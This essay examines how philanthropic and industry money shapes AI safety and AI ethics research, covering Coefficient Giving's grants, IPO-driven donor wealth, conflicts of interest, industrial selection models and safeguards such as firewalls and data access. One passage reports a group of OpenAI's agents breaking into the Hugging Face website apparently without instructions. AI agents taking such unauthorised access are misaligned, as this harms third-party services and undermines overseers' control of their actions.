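Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation about it. A public agency that sends proposals to outside reviewers would find it hard to commit $160 million so quickly. Speed matters a lot if Resolution is right that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. It also means that a handful of people at Coefficient Giving decided which approach to alignment would get more money than most academic fields of this size ever receive.

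In the announcement, Resolution argues that the laboratories are building a dangerous technology very fast and adds, "This is bad!" It also promises to look for evidence that alignment is hard, which would be unwelcome to a company trying to reassure its investors. But Resolution will need access to capable AI models for its automated research, so some of the grant will probably go to the laboratories as fees.

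Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, received $36 million in November 2025. It became much better known the following July, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside organisation to analyse the breach. Redwood had a large grant from another funder, so it could risk losing OpenAI's goodwill. An investigator that relied on OpenAI for its salaries would have had an obvious conflict of interest.

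### From share prices to safety budgets

Redwood's independence from OpenAI depends on how independent its donors are from the industry. Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was assuming that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public and that donors would give as quickly as Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, had assumed in a May 2026 essay.

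Ransohoff estimated that the two listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spend 10% of that each year, they will give away $37 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that even the wealthy had tended to give 1–1.5% a year. At 1.5%, donors would give less than $6 billion. Berger considered 10% reasonable but stressed that everything depends on the value of two volatile companies.

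Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company had also promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. At the listing valuation, that 5% is worth $75 billion. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in donation matching, and some early employees could have their gifts matched three to one.

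The wealth of Anthropic's founders, employees and early backers depends on how investors value the company. Some of these people donate to Coefficient Giving or another adviser, whose staff choose which research groups to support, including some that study Anthropic. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes independent scrutiny of frontier AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding increasingly depends on what the companies under scrutiny are worth.

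Suppose a safety group has a $10 million budget, $6 million of which comes from donors who each give away a fixed percentage of their Anthropic stock every year. If the share price halves, the group loses $3 million, even if every donor admires its work. The price might fall because an Anthropic model has caused a serious accident. The group would then have to lay off staff just when the public most needed an outside investigation.

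The same link helps in a boom, when more capable models raise Anthropic's valuation and so increase the money available to study those models. Donors can also weaken the link by selling their shares early and holding cash or other investments instead. And the group has little reason to soften a report to protect the share price, since a small non-profit is unlikely to change the value of a $1.5 trillion company by much.

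Even if the donors diversify their shares, they may still hold similar opinions about AI. People who have spent years at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company should build frontier AI, or they would have left. They may generously fund research on making such models safer and show less interest in a group that wants to stop Anthropic from building them. This would be industrial selection by individuals instead of by a company, and it could happen without any donor threatening anyone.

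*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, makes a similar complaint, asking what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. "Moloch" is the writer Scott Alexander's name for a competitive trap that leaves everyone worse off. The essay describes the risk fairly, but such employees were not yet the main funders in 2025, when Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money.

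Berger rejected the suggestion that his organisation was "the Anthropic Foundation". He called Anthropic's donors a collection of individuals and expected far fewer than half of the new philanthropists to follow Coefficient Giving's advice. Roughly half of the expected wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own grants. That foundation has a much more direct conflict of interest if it pays researchers to find fault with OpenAI's models, because it is the company's controlling shareholder, with a 26% stake and the power to appoint the board.

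### Ties to the companies and rules about them

Coefficient Giving's connections with the laboratories go back to 2017, when Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its account of the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the organization and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, another senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

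Moskovitz and Tuna were also among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 they transferred their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit so they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

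The transfer removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since the couple gain nothing personally when Anthropic's shares rise. But outsiders cannot tell what the non-profit will do with the money. If it funds AI safety research, the budgets of some groups that scrutinise Anthropic will still depend on Anthropic's value. Naming the non-profit would be easy and would settle the question.

Moskovitz's public comments don't suggest that the investment has made him loyal to Anthropic. He told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He said this as the company was selling its shares to the public, when an early backer with purely financial motives would have kept quiet.

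Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then require an employee to disclose a conflict to the people approving the grant or to withdraw from the decision, or it can require an independent review. Employees may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and the policy discourages them from sitting on grantees' boards.

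Such rules suit a small field in which funders and researchers know one another well. Berger, for example, disclosed in a footnote to his letter that his wife became a research manager at MATS in December 2025. Another employee can handle a MATS grant in his place. But a staff policy can do little about a conflict that arises from the wealth of the couple who provide most of the budget, because no employee can stand in for them.

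In October 2026 Coefficient Giving addressed part of this problem. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety, and it will now immediately give a malaria charity any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

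This arrangement is clever because a charity that buys mosquito nets has no say over which AI company gets investigated. But it covers only Coefficient Giving's own investments, and donors who hold Anthropic shares themselves will probably matter far more.

### The critics of concentrated philanthropy

Many critics would still object if donors sold all their AI shares, because they think too few people decide what counts as an important risk.

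In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, people concerned with the far future and scholars of human extinction have merged into one community with its own ways of deciding what is true. They examined the community's online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. A student might find the subject on a forum, take advice from a careers organisation that shares the forum's assumptions, and enter a competition judged by people who took the same route. Large donations help pay for each step, and each step strengthens the belief that catastrophic risk deserves the most attention.

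Coefficient Giving's history fits much of this account. Berger told Smith that it funds "a lot of the EA infrastructure", the organisations of the effective altruism movement. MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants, and its alumni go on to staff safety teams in companies and governments. Even in 2015, eight of the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants went to people or organisations in the movement.

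Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community reproduces its beliefs, but they don't measure how different the research would look with other funders. The beliefs of a close community can also be correct. Berger was sceptical of the AI work when he joined, but changed his mind as AI progressed faster than he expected. He now thinks his colleagues' early predictions, which many people found strange, are coming true. Systems that break into websites without instructions make the fear of uncontrolled AI look much more reasonable than it did in 2015.

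The community's success at predicting one kind of danger is weaker evidence that it divides its attention well among dangers. Someone can be right about rogue agents and still give too little attention to an algorithm that denies people bail. With one dominant funder, such a mistake could last for years, because researchers who disagree have few other places to apply for grants.

Reich's objection is about democracy more than AI. He defines big philanthropy as the use of private assets for public influence, and argues that citizens should examine this power instead of just being grateful for it. His example is Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich has ideas about education too, but he doesn't have the money to act on them. American taxpayers also subsidise the donations of the rich through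 tax deductions.

Reich does see a proper role for large donors in paying for long experiments that politicians would avoid, and then asking the public or a legislature to adopt what works. By that standard, funding a new test for dangerous AI is legitimate if elected governments later decide whether to require it. Funding both the test and a campaign to make it compulsory would be harder to defend.

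Berger replied that large donations are an extension of ordinary charity, in which people act on their own idea of a good world without asking for a majority's permission. He also argued that voters neglect people who cannot vote, such as poor people abroad or future residents of a city. The same argument could apply to people who would suffer from an AI disaster decades from now. Their absence from elections is a reason for someone to consider their interests, but it doesn't mean that a couple in California should represent them.

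The two men were fairly close in practice. Reich had been on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy separated from it, and he recommended Coefficient Giving to new donors who wanted to spend quickly without hiring a large staff. Asterisk, the magazine that hosted their debate about concentrated philanthropy, also receives money from Coefficient Giving. It disclosed this, and its editors control what it publishes.

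### Work that nobody else would pay for

Berger defends the spending by arguing that somebody has to investigate AI companies before governments are ready to. He told Smith that governments move too slowly to create safeguards for AI and that "you don't necessarily want" companies to regulate themselves. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, but these have struggled to keep their staff. Meanwhile, philanthropy can train specialists whom regulators may later hire. He thinks an organisation like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

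This argument was strongest in the early years. In 2015, few donors took AI risk seriously, and neither companies nor public agencies were spending much on it. Anyone who wants to study alignment can now also apply for funding from OpenAI, Google DeepMind's joint programme or the British government's Alignment Project. A donor who pays for ordinary alignment research in 2026 is partly funding work that the laboratories have good commercial reasons to fund themselves.

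The case remains strong for work that a company might dislike, such as investigating its accidents or testing whether its safety claims are true. A laboratory can pay for an outside inspection, but then it chooses the inspector. Governments have the authority to inspect, but the British institute needed the laboratories' cooperation to access their models. Coefficient Giving's money is therefore most valuable where it pays for people who can disagree with a laboratory without losing their jobs. By that standard, the $36 million for Redwood looks easier to justify than a similar sum for making models follow instructions slightly better.

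### Foundations with other priorities

Some foundations have tried to balance the attention given to catastrophic risks. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. It focuses on democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society. It studies how AI affects people the industry tends to overlook.

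The amounts in the table are a mixture of yearly spending, promises and assets, so they show only the rough scale of each funder.

| Funder | Amount | Source of the money | Main AI topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $157 million spent in 2025 on technical safety alone | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna | Misbehaving models, interpretability, control |
| Humanity AI | $500 million promised over five years | Ten foundations | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |
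| DAIR's first donors | $3.7 million at its launch | Several foundations | Harm to marginalised groups, alternatives to Big Tech's AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares worth about $130 billion | OpenAI | Includes resilience to AI and treatments for disease |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | Shares worth about $75 billion at the listing price | Anthropic | Undecided; possibly the effects on jobs |

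Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year for five broad subjects, about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025. Not all of it will go to research, and the ten foundations may have spent some of it on similar work even without a coalition. Funding differs far more between individual institutions. Resolution's base grant alone is 29 times what DAIR had at its launch. Part of that gap reflects cost, since Resolution wants a lot of computing and highly paid mathematicians, while a study of how AI affects warehouse workers mainly needs people's time.

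The older foundations also have some technology money, since the Omidyar Network's came from eBay and Mozilla makes a web browser. But their income depends much less on the value of Anthropic or OpenAI, and a blind spot is less likely to affect all ten boards than a single one.

New AI fortunes could narrow the funding gap between topics. Anthropic named the effects of AI on the labour market as one possible use of its fund, and says it has already committed $200 million to the subject. At the listing price, 1% of the fund would be worth $750 million, more than Humanity AI has promised in total. But Anthropic will own the fund outright, so economists who used it to study whether Claude puts people out of work would depend on money from the company that sells Claude.

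## How funding can steer a field without dictating results

None of the cases so far includes good evidence that a funder told an outside researcher what to conclude. But funders can change a field in other ways, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several open to technology companies. A company can fund researchers whose work already suits it, pay for research on other causes of a harm, publish only the results it likes, design studies that are unlikely to find problems, or control the data that outsiders need. Their technology examples come mostly from social media, whose effects researchers have studied for longer than those of chatbots. For some of these methods, the best evidence still comes from the tobacco, drug and food industries.

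### Choosing whom to fund

Studies funded by drug and medical device makers tend to report better results for the funders' products. Reviewers who receive money from the soft drinks industry are much more likely than others to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite no similar comparison of funded and unfunded work on technology, so the effect on results there is mostly inferred from other industries.

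The evidence is better on which technology researchers get support. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for ties between 1,210 authors and four companies: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. For each author, they added up the years in which each company had funded or collaborated with them. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total.

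That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the team found ties for only 21% of the authors. Support could be concentrated because companies want to promote a few sympathetic academics, or because they prefer to work with well-known people. The team could not tell whether the ties were a cause or a result of prominence.

### The industrial selection model

Industrial selection can mislead a whole field even if every researcher is honest. Holman and Bruner (2017) make the main argument for this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, starting with a medical disaster.

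In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others checked whether a drug made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick test. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their test became standard even among scientists the companies didn't fund. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying, and by then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people.

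Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies funded him, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies hardly needed to argue with anyone. When another early enthusiast found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

A sceptic could still suspect that the money had unconsciously influenced these scientists. Holman and Bruner therefore simulated a community of 20 researchers whose judgement money could not affect. The researchers have to find out whether a drug, which works 45% of the time, is better than no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The simulation runs in rounds:

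1. Each researcher tests whichever option they currently believe is better. Without company money, they run between 50 and 100 trials per round.
2. Their methods differ, because they don't all count the same outcomes as a success. One method might make the drug appear to work 49% of the time and another 42%.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
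4. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for 20 extra trials per round in one version and 100 in another.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement starts with random beliefs and copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy someone who runs more trials.

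The last step gives the company a lasting influence. If all 19 remaining researchers run 75 trials per round, each has about a 5% chance of passing on their method to the newcomer. If the company pays one of them to run 100 more, that researcher's chance rises to about 11%.

Company money made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, which was to leave patients untreated. Even small payments had this effect, and larger ones had more. If all the researchers used the same method, the money made no difference, because the company could not choose researchers by their method.

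Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funded every researcher who ran more than 75 trials, which made the problem worse. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone and 80 with company money qualified for public money too, while an unfunded colleague who ran 70 got nothing. The community did much better when the agency ignored the trials the company had paid for.

The result depends on researchers using different methods, the field rewarding output, and the company being free to choose whom it funds. AI research seems to meet all three conditions. Other assumptions are less realistic. The simulated company knows exactly how each method affects the results, whereas a real one has to guess from published work. The simulated researchers also never criticise one another's methods. Real fields often correct themselves through such criticism, although cardiologists took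 about a decade to do so.

The simulation also concerns a wrong answer to a factual question, whereas the worry in AI ethics and safety is more often that nobody asks certain questions.

### An invented example about topics

Funding can change which questions a field studies by helping some researchers produce more work. In an invented example, 50 of 100 researchers study technical fixes for AI systems, and the other 50 study whether anyone should deploy the systems at all. Each researcher writes two papers. A company then gives 20 researchers in the first group enough money to double their output, so that group writes 140 papers while the other still writes 100. The share of papers on technical fixes rises from 50% to about 58%.

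Now suppose a new generation of 100 researchers replaces the old one and chooses topics in proportion to the papers they read. The company again doubles the output of 20 people who study technical fixes.

| Generation | Researchers on technical fixes | Papers on technical fixes | Papers on whether to deploy | Share on technical fixes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 50 | 140 | 100 | 58% |
| Second | 58 | 157 | 83 | 65% |
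| Third | 65 | 171 | 69 | 71% |

Nobody has changed their mind, and every paper may be correct. If the company stops paying after the first generation, the share stays at 58%, because the recruits have already chosen their subjects.

In the first generation, the company's money doesn't reduce research on deployment, which still produces 100 papers. That research shrinks later, and only because the number of jobs is fixed. If the money also created new jobs, research on deployment could stay the same size while becoming a smaller share of a larger field.

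The example probably exaggerates how closely recruits follow the literature. If half of them ignore it and split evenly between the two subjects, the second generation's share is 62% instead of 65%. The share eventually levels off at about 64%, so the company still changes the field but doesn't take it over.

### Distraction

Tobacco companies used a research council to draw attention away from their product. As Abdalla and Abdalla describe, the council looked for projects that blamed smokers' diseases on other causes. When it could not find any, it steered money towards the basic science of cancer, because proposals that left out tobacco were less threatening. Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise and obesity, which shifted some of the blame from sugary drinks to inactivity.

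Accurate research, such as research showing that exercise matters to health, can still mislead people. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses an example about sneezing to explain how. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has a cold and, independently, a 50% chance that the pollen count is high. The chance of sneezing is 10% with neither, 80% with only one and 90% with both. A person who starts sneezing should raise their estimate of having a cold from 50% to 65%. If they then learn that the pollen count is high, they should lower it to 53%, because the pollen may explain the sneezing.

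Suppose someone is sneezing and wants to know whether they have a cold or an allergy. If a company that profits from colds pays for pollen counts and nobody pays for a cold test, the person will keep getting accurate but one-sided evidence that makes a cold seem less likely, even if they reason correctly at each step.

O'Connor and Freeborn's main cases come from food and tobacco. For technology, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a study in which Facebook argued that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter also funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. This work could be useful, but it treats users' behaviour as the problem and leaves the platforms' design alone.

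The 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives some support to this suspicion. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread it. The research on platforms received about twice as many citations per paper, so other scientists were still interested in it. However, the team could not show that companies had redirected anyone. The companies may have funded people who already studied users' behaviour, which would be both selection and distraction.

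### Selective publication and study design

A company controls its own research more tightly than it controls any university project. Meta has published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people recover from grief, live longer and vote. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked documents showing that Meta had also privately studied Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. In 2025 four Meta employees accused the company of hiding research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that it would have deleted such data only to protect children's privacy.

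Publishing only successes can mislead even if every published figure is correct. In 2023 Facebook employees reported that hate speech had fallen after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. If a company tries 20 useless measures, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look successful, and the company can publish that one.

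The choice of what to measure can have a similar effect. When Twitter, now X, tested notes in which users corrected misleading posts, its researchers measured how much people engaged with a post after a note appeared. By then, most of the sharing had usually happened. Suppose users would share a false post 1,000 times, including 900 times before the note appears. If the note halves the remaining 100 shares, measuring only what happens afterwards would show a 50% reduction, even though total sharing falls by only 5%.

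Many experiments also ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks. Depression or extremism that built up over years may not disappear in that time, so these experiments could miss real harm. Independent researchers use this design too, often because it is practical, so a company that prefers it can find plenty of honest proposals to fund.

### Control of data

Outsiders cannot study a platform or an AI model well without information from the company that runs it. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow public posts. X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Academics in an earlier data-sharing scheme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After publishing several papers, they learned that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing from the data. Bak-Coleman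 and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate.

A company can also share data in a way that keeps researchers from studying the question most awkward for it. Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users through the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The laboratories can publish whatever they find, but they may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had studied this question and found that 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

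Meta's project on the 2020 US election had much better protection. Joshua Tucker, one of the academics in charge, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money from Facebook was "crucial to our independence". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023) says the academics had full independence throughout. The project's outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, confirmed much of this. He and several researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the work.

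But Wagner also wrote, in a Science article he discussed with Tech Policy Press, that this was "independence by permission" and no model for future projects. In a passage quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, he wrote that Meta had "set the agenda". Meta had to approve every experiment, and the two lead academics already had ties to the company. It later emerged that Meta had taken 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Meta had good reasons to limit harmful content around an election, but the reviewers of the first papers did not know about the measures and could not account for them.

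The project's findings may well be right about Facebook in late 2020, but they are weaker evidence about an ordinary month. The academics could not have fixed this by refusing more money.

### Researchers who adjust their own plans

Applicants also change their work to suit funders before anyone asks them to. The best evidence comes from interviews with 90 academics at AI research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia, reported in *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024). Some said they had changed their research plans to match industry's interests. Others kept their plans but described them differently. One scholar had watched colleagues in the humanities "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because the subject still attracted money. Another said they would have looked "more like a traditional humanities scholar"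 if free to follow their own interests.

All 90 belonged to networks with AI in their name, so people who had refused to adapt were probably missing. The interviews show that adjustment happens, but not how common it is across universities.

Redescribing a project can matter less than changing its plan. *Studying People to Study AI* describes a doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmark scores. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the social questions while keeping the appearance of an ordinary AI thesis. The pressure came from the supervisor, with no company involved. The student may succeed, but any time spent on benchmarks to keep up appearances leaves less for the social questions.

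Cost also pushes researchers towards computational work. One person interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* abandoned a roughly $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A funder who offers $50,000 to anyone with a good idea about AI's effects on people therefore favours computational work, perhaps without realising it.

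### How ethical questions become technical ones

Anne Gerdes, who works on the ethics of technology, argues that industry money has helped turn ethical questions into technical ones. Technology companies tend to assume that moral problems have engineering solutions, which they are good at providing, and they fund researchers who can work on such solutions. Academics who want to be useful then spend their time fixing the companies' systems, and questions about who holds power over whom come to seem outside the subject.

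To illustrate a question that no repair can settle, she cites the psychological tests that Denmark used to judge whether parents could care for their children. Greenlandic parents failed more often than Danish ones because the tests took Danish culture for granted. The tests did not use AI, but a company could easily fund an algorithm that predicts their results. Even if engineers made the algorithm equally accurate for both groups, Greenlandic families would still lose children because of a bad test.

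Gerdes wants researchers to start with the people AI harms most and to treat its use as a choice. In the invented example, she would defend the 50 researchers who study whether to deploy. She disagrees with Abdalla and Abdalla's suggestion to separate ethics from computer science, because critics need to understand the systems they criticise. She also accepts that much of the repair work has been valuable.

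Gerdes describes the change more convincingly than she explains its cause. Computer scientists would probably prefer technical questions whoever paid them, as the NSF's requirement for "computational innovation" suggests. Gerdes also points to a call for 100 million Danish kroner of research on digital democracy from two foundations whose money comes from roof windows. She thinks they too were paying to deal with problems that technology companies had caused. If so, companies can set the research agenda by causing problems that others feel obliged to study, and replacing company grants with public money would not change that.

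### The case for industry funding

Without company money, much of this research would not happen. The US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation and disinformation during the four years of the Biden administration, and has since cut funding for such work. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024 alone, although only a small part of that can have gone to studying its products' social effects. In the invented example, the company pays for 40 extra papers, and anyone who wants to refuse the money should explain who else would pay for them.

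This is a good argument for having the money, but not for letting the company choose who receives it. A public body could fund as many papers with the same sum. Companies might give less, however, if they couldn't choose the recipients. Amazon accepted a firewall in its programme with the NSF, so at least one company was willing to pay without choosing the winners, although its logo still appeared on the call for proposals.

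Companies also have data and expertise that universities lack. Only Meta could change what its users saw during an election to find out how they would react. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of industry influence, do not want to separate companies from universities completely. They think collaboration gives academics access to data and helps their findings reach products. But this is a stronger argument for access to data than for grants. A law or an independent panel could decide who gets the data, and the company's engineers could still explain what it means.

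Many funded researchers resent the suggestion that money changed their opinions, and they can often prove that it did not. Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano, for example, were interested in AI safety before the Future of Life Institute funded them. Such evidence fully answers a charge of corruption, but not a charge of industrial selection, in which a company funds people for the views they already hold. Holman and Bruner see an advantage in the idea of industrial selection, because it lets critics discuss bias in a field without insulting anyone in it.

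Defenders can also say that no funder is neutral. Universities decide whom to promote, and governments favour some subjects over others. Berman and colleagues found that universities and national funders rewarded research with "impact", which they largely took to mean applied work with outside partners, so some of the pressure to please companies came from public funding.

This shows that critics have no unsteered field to compare with company-funded research. They can still object when one kind of funder steers too much of the field, or when a funder has a financial interest in the answer. A mixture of funders helps only if they want different things. If the government rewards academics for working with companies, its money may add less variety than you'd expect from a public funder.

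I think these arguments justify taking a good deal of industry money, particularly for expensive experiments that need a company's data. They are a much weaker defence of letting the company choose the topic, the researcher and the data all at once.

### Safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards deals with some of these routes and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
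|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of who paid | The choice of topics and researchers |
| Firewall | Selection of researchers by the company | The wording of the call; applicants who adjust |
| Pooled fund | Selection and distraction | Control of data; favouritism towards past winners |
| Guaranteed payment | Fear of losing money during a project | The original choice; hopes of renewal |
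| Publication rights | Suppression of outside research | Study design; the company's internal research |
| Public computing | Dependence on company machines | Access to company models and user data |
| Legal access to data | Control of data | Who can afford to use it |
| Refusal of industry money | Financial pressure on the researcher | Control of data; grants to other people |

Disclosure works badly at present. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than half of the papers with recent industry ties disclosed them. A grant to one author from any of the four companies counted as a tie, which is a broad definition. Even so, public records contained only 14% of the years of company funding that journal editors listed on their own CVs, and unrestricted gifts are especially easy to miss. Better disclosure wouldn't stop a company from selecting researchers, but a public agency needs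 it to discount the work that companies paid for, as in Holman and Bruner's more successful version.

O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that public bodies could pool companies' money and give it to the scientists who would best serve the public. They acknowledge that companies would try to influence these bodies, and that rewarding past success can favor the scientists a company already chose to fund.

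In the invented example, the effect of such a fund depends on its rules. Suppose a public agency pays for two more papers from each of 20 researchers in the first generation, on top of the company's grants. If it picks the most productive people, it picks the same 20 as the company, and the share of papers on technical fixes rises from 58% to 64%. If it ignores company-funded papers, or holds a lottery among sound proposals, its grants should divide evenly and the share falls to 57%. To restore the original balance, it would have to give all 20 grants to people who study whether to deploy. An impartial agency therefore only dilutes the company's influence, and an agency that wanted to cancel it would have to deliberately favor research on whether to deploy.

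A firewall protects researchers during review, while guaranteed payment protects them after the award. The NSF's firewall kept Amazon out of the review, but the call for proposals could already have influenced what researchers chose to propose. Guaranteeing every instalment would have removed the threat of nonpayment in the Munich gift letter, but the hope of a second gift could still have influenced the institute.

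A right to publish protects only studies by outsiders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethics approval, and perhaps registration, before a study of people begins, so that readers can see how many studies companies never published. Governments could also make companies release internal research after a fixed period, but a company might respond by not doing the research.

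Public computing is most useful to people whose work runs on computers. If a study of people costs $300,000 and most of that pays for staff and participants, free computing will hardly help. Governments that provide computing but no money for such studies could widen the gap between technical and social research.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Bak-Coleman and colleagues welcome this, and suggest secure rooms like those that protect US census records, with independent boards to decide who may enter. The law doesn't give outsiders a general right to examine an AI laboratory's unreleased models. Researchers with a legal right to data still have few ways to check that the data are complete, as the users of Social Science One discovered.

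Refusing industry money is the simplest safeguard, and it protected the academics on the 2020 election project from one obvious conflict of interest. It is easier for people with secure salaries, who can wait for another grant, than for doctoral students, who usually can't. The company can also still give a refused award to someone less critical.

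## What studies of papers and researchers have measured

Researchers have looked for the influence of company money on AI research mainly by counting who received it and by comparing what people inside and outside the companies study. Neither method shows that the money changed anyone's choice of topic.

### How many professors have had company money

The best-known figure comes from Abdalla and Abdalla. They searched the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from the 14 companies on their Big Tech list. They classed 49 of the professors as working on AI ethics because they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

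Nineteen of the 49 had received a grant or award directly from Big Tech at some point in their careers, and 14 apparently had not. The other 16 had published too little about their funding to tell. Abdalla and Abdalla left those 16 out and reported 58% (19 of 33). The share among all 49 would be 39% if none of the 16 had received such money and 71% if all of them had.

It is hard to say which end is closer to the truth. One award on a website was enough to count a professor as a yes, while a no required a fairly full CV, which probably raised the 58%. But some professors may have left company awards off their CVs, which would have lowered it.

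The table gives the same calculation for direct funding in all three groups.

| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known | Possible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The most relevant comparison is in the AI row. Professors who worked on AI of any kind were just as likely to have had Big Tech grants as those who had written about its ethics, though many people belong to both groups. The figures therefore provide no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers. A simpler explanation is that companies fund a lot of AI research, and computer scientists who write about AI ethics are mostly AI researchers. Even the gap between ethics professors and computer science as a whole is only about two people out of 33.

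Companies could still have practised industrial selection by choosing which ethics researchers to fund. Testing this would require comparing the research topics of the 19 funded professors with those of the 14 unfunded ones. Abdalla and Abdalla did not make this comparison, so their claim that Big Tech can influence what ethics professors work on is inferred from the funding alone.

They also reported that 97% of the ethics professors with known funding (32 of 33) had some financial tie to Big Tech. Ties include doctoral fellowships, consulting, internships and any other job at any time, so a summer job at Microsoft 20 years ago counts as much as a current grant. By the same definition, 84% of all the computer science professors had a tie, as did 88% of those in AI. The 88% figure may be unreliable, because the published breakdown by university repeats the ethics professors' numbers for Stanford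 and Berkeley and does not add up to the total.

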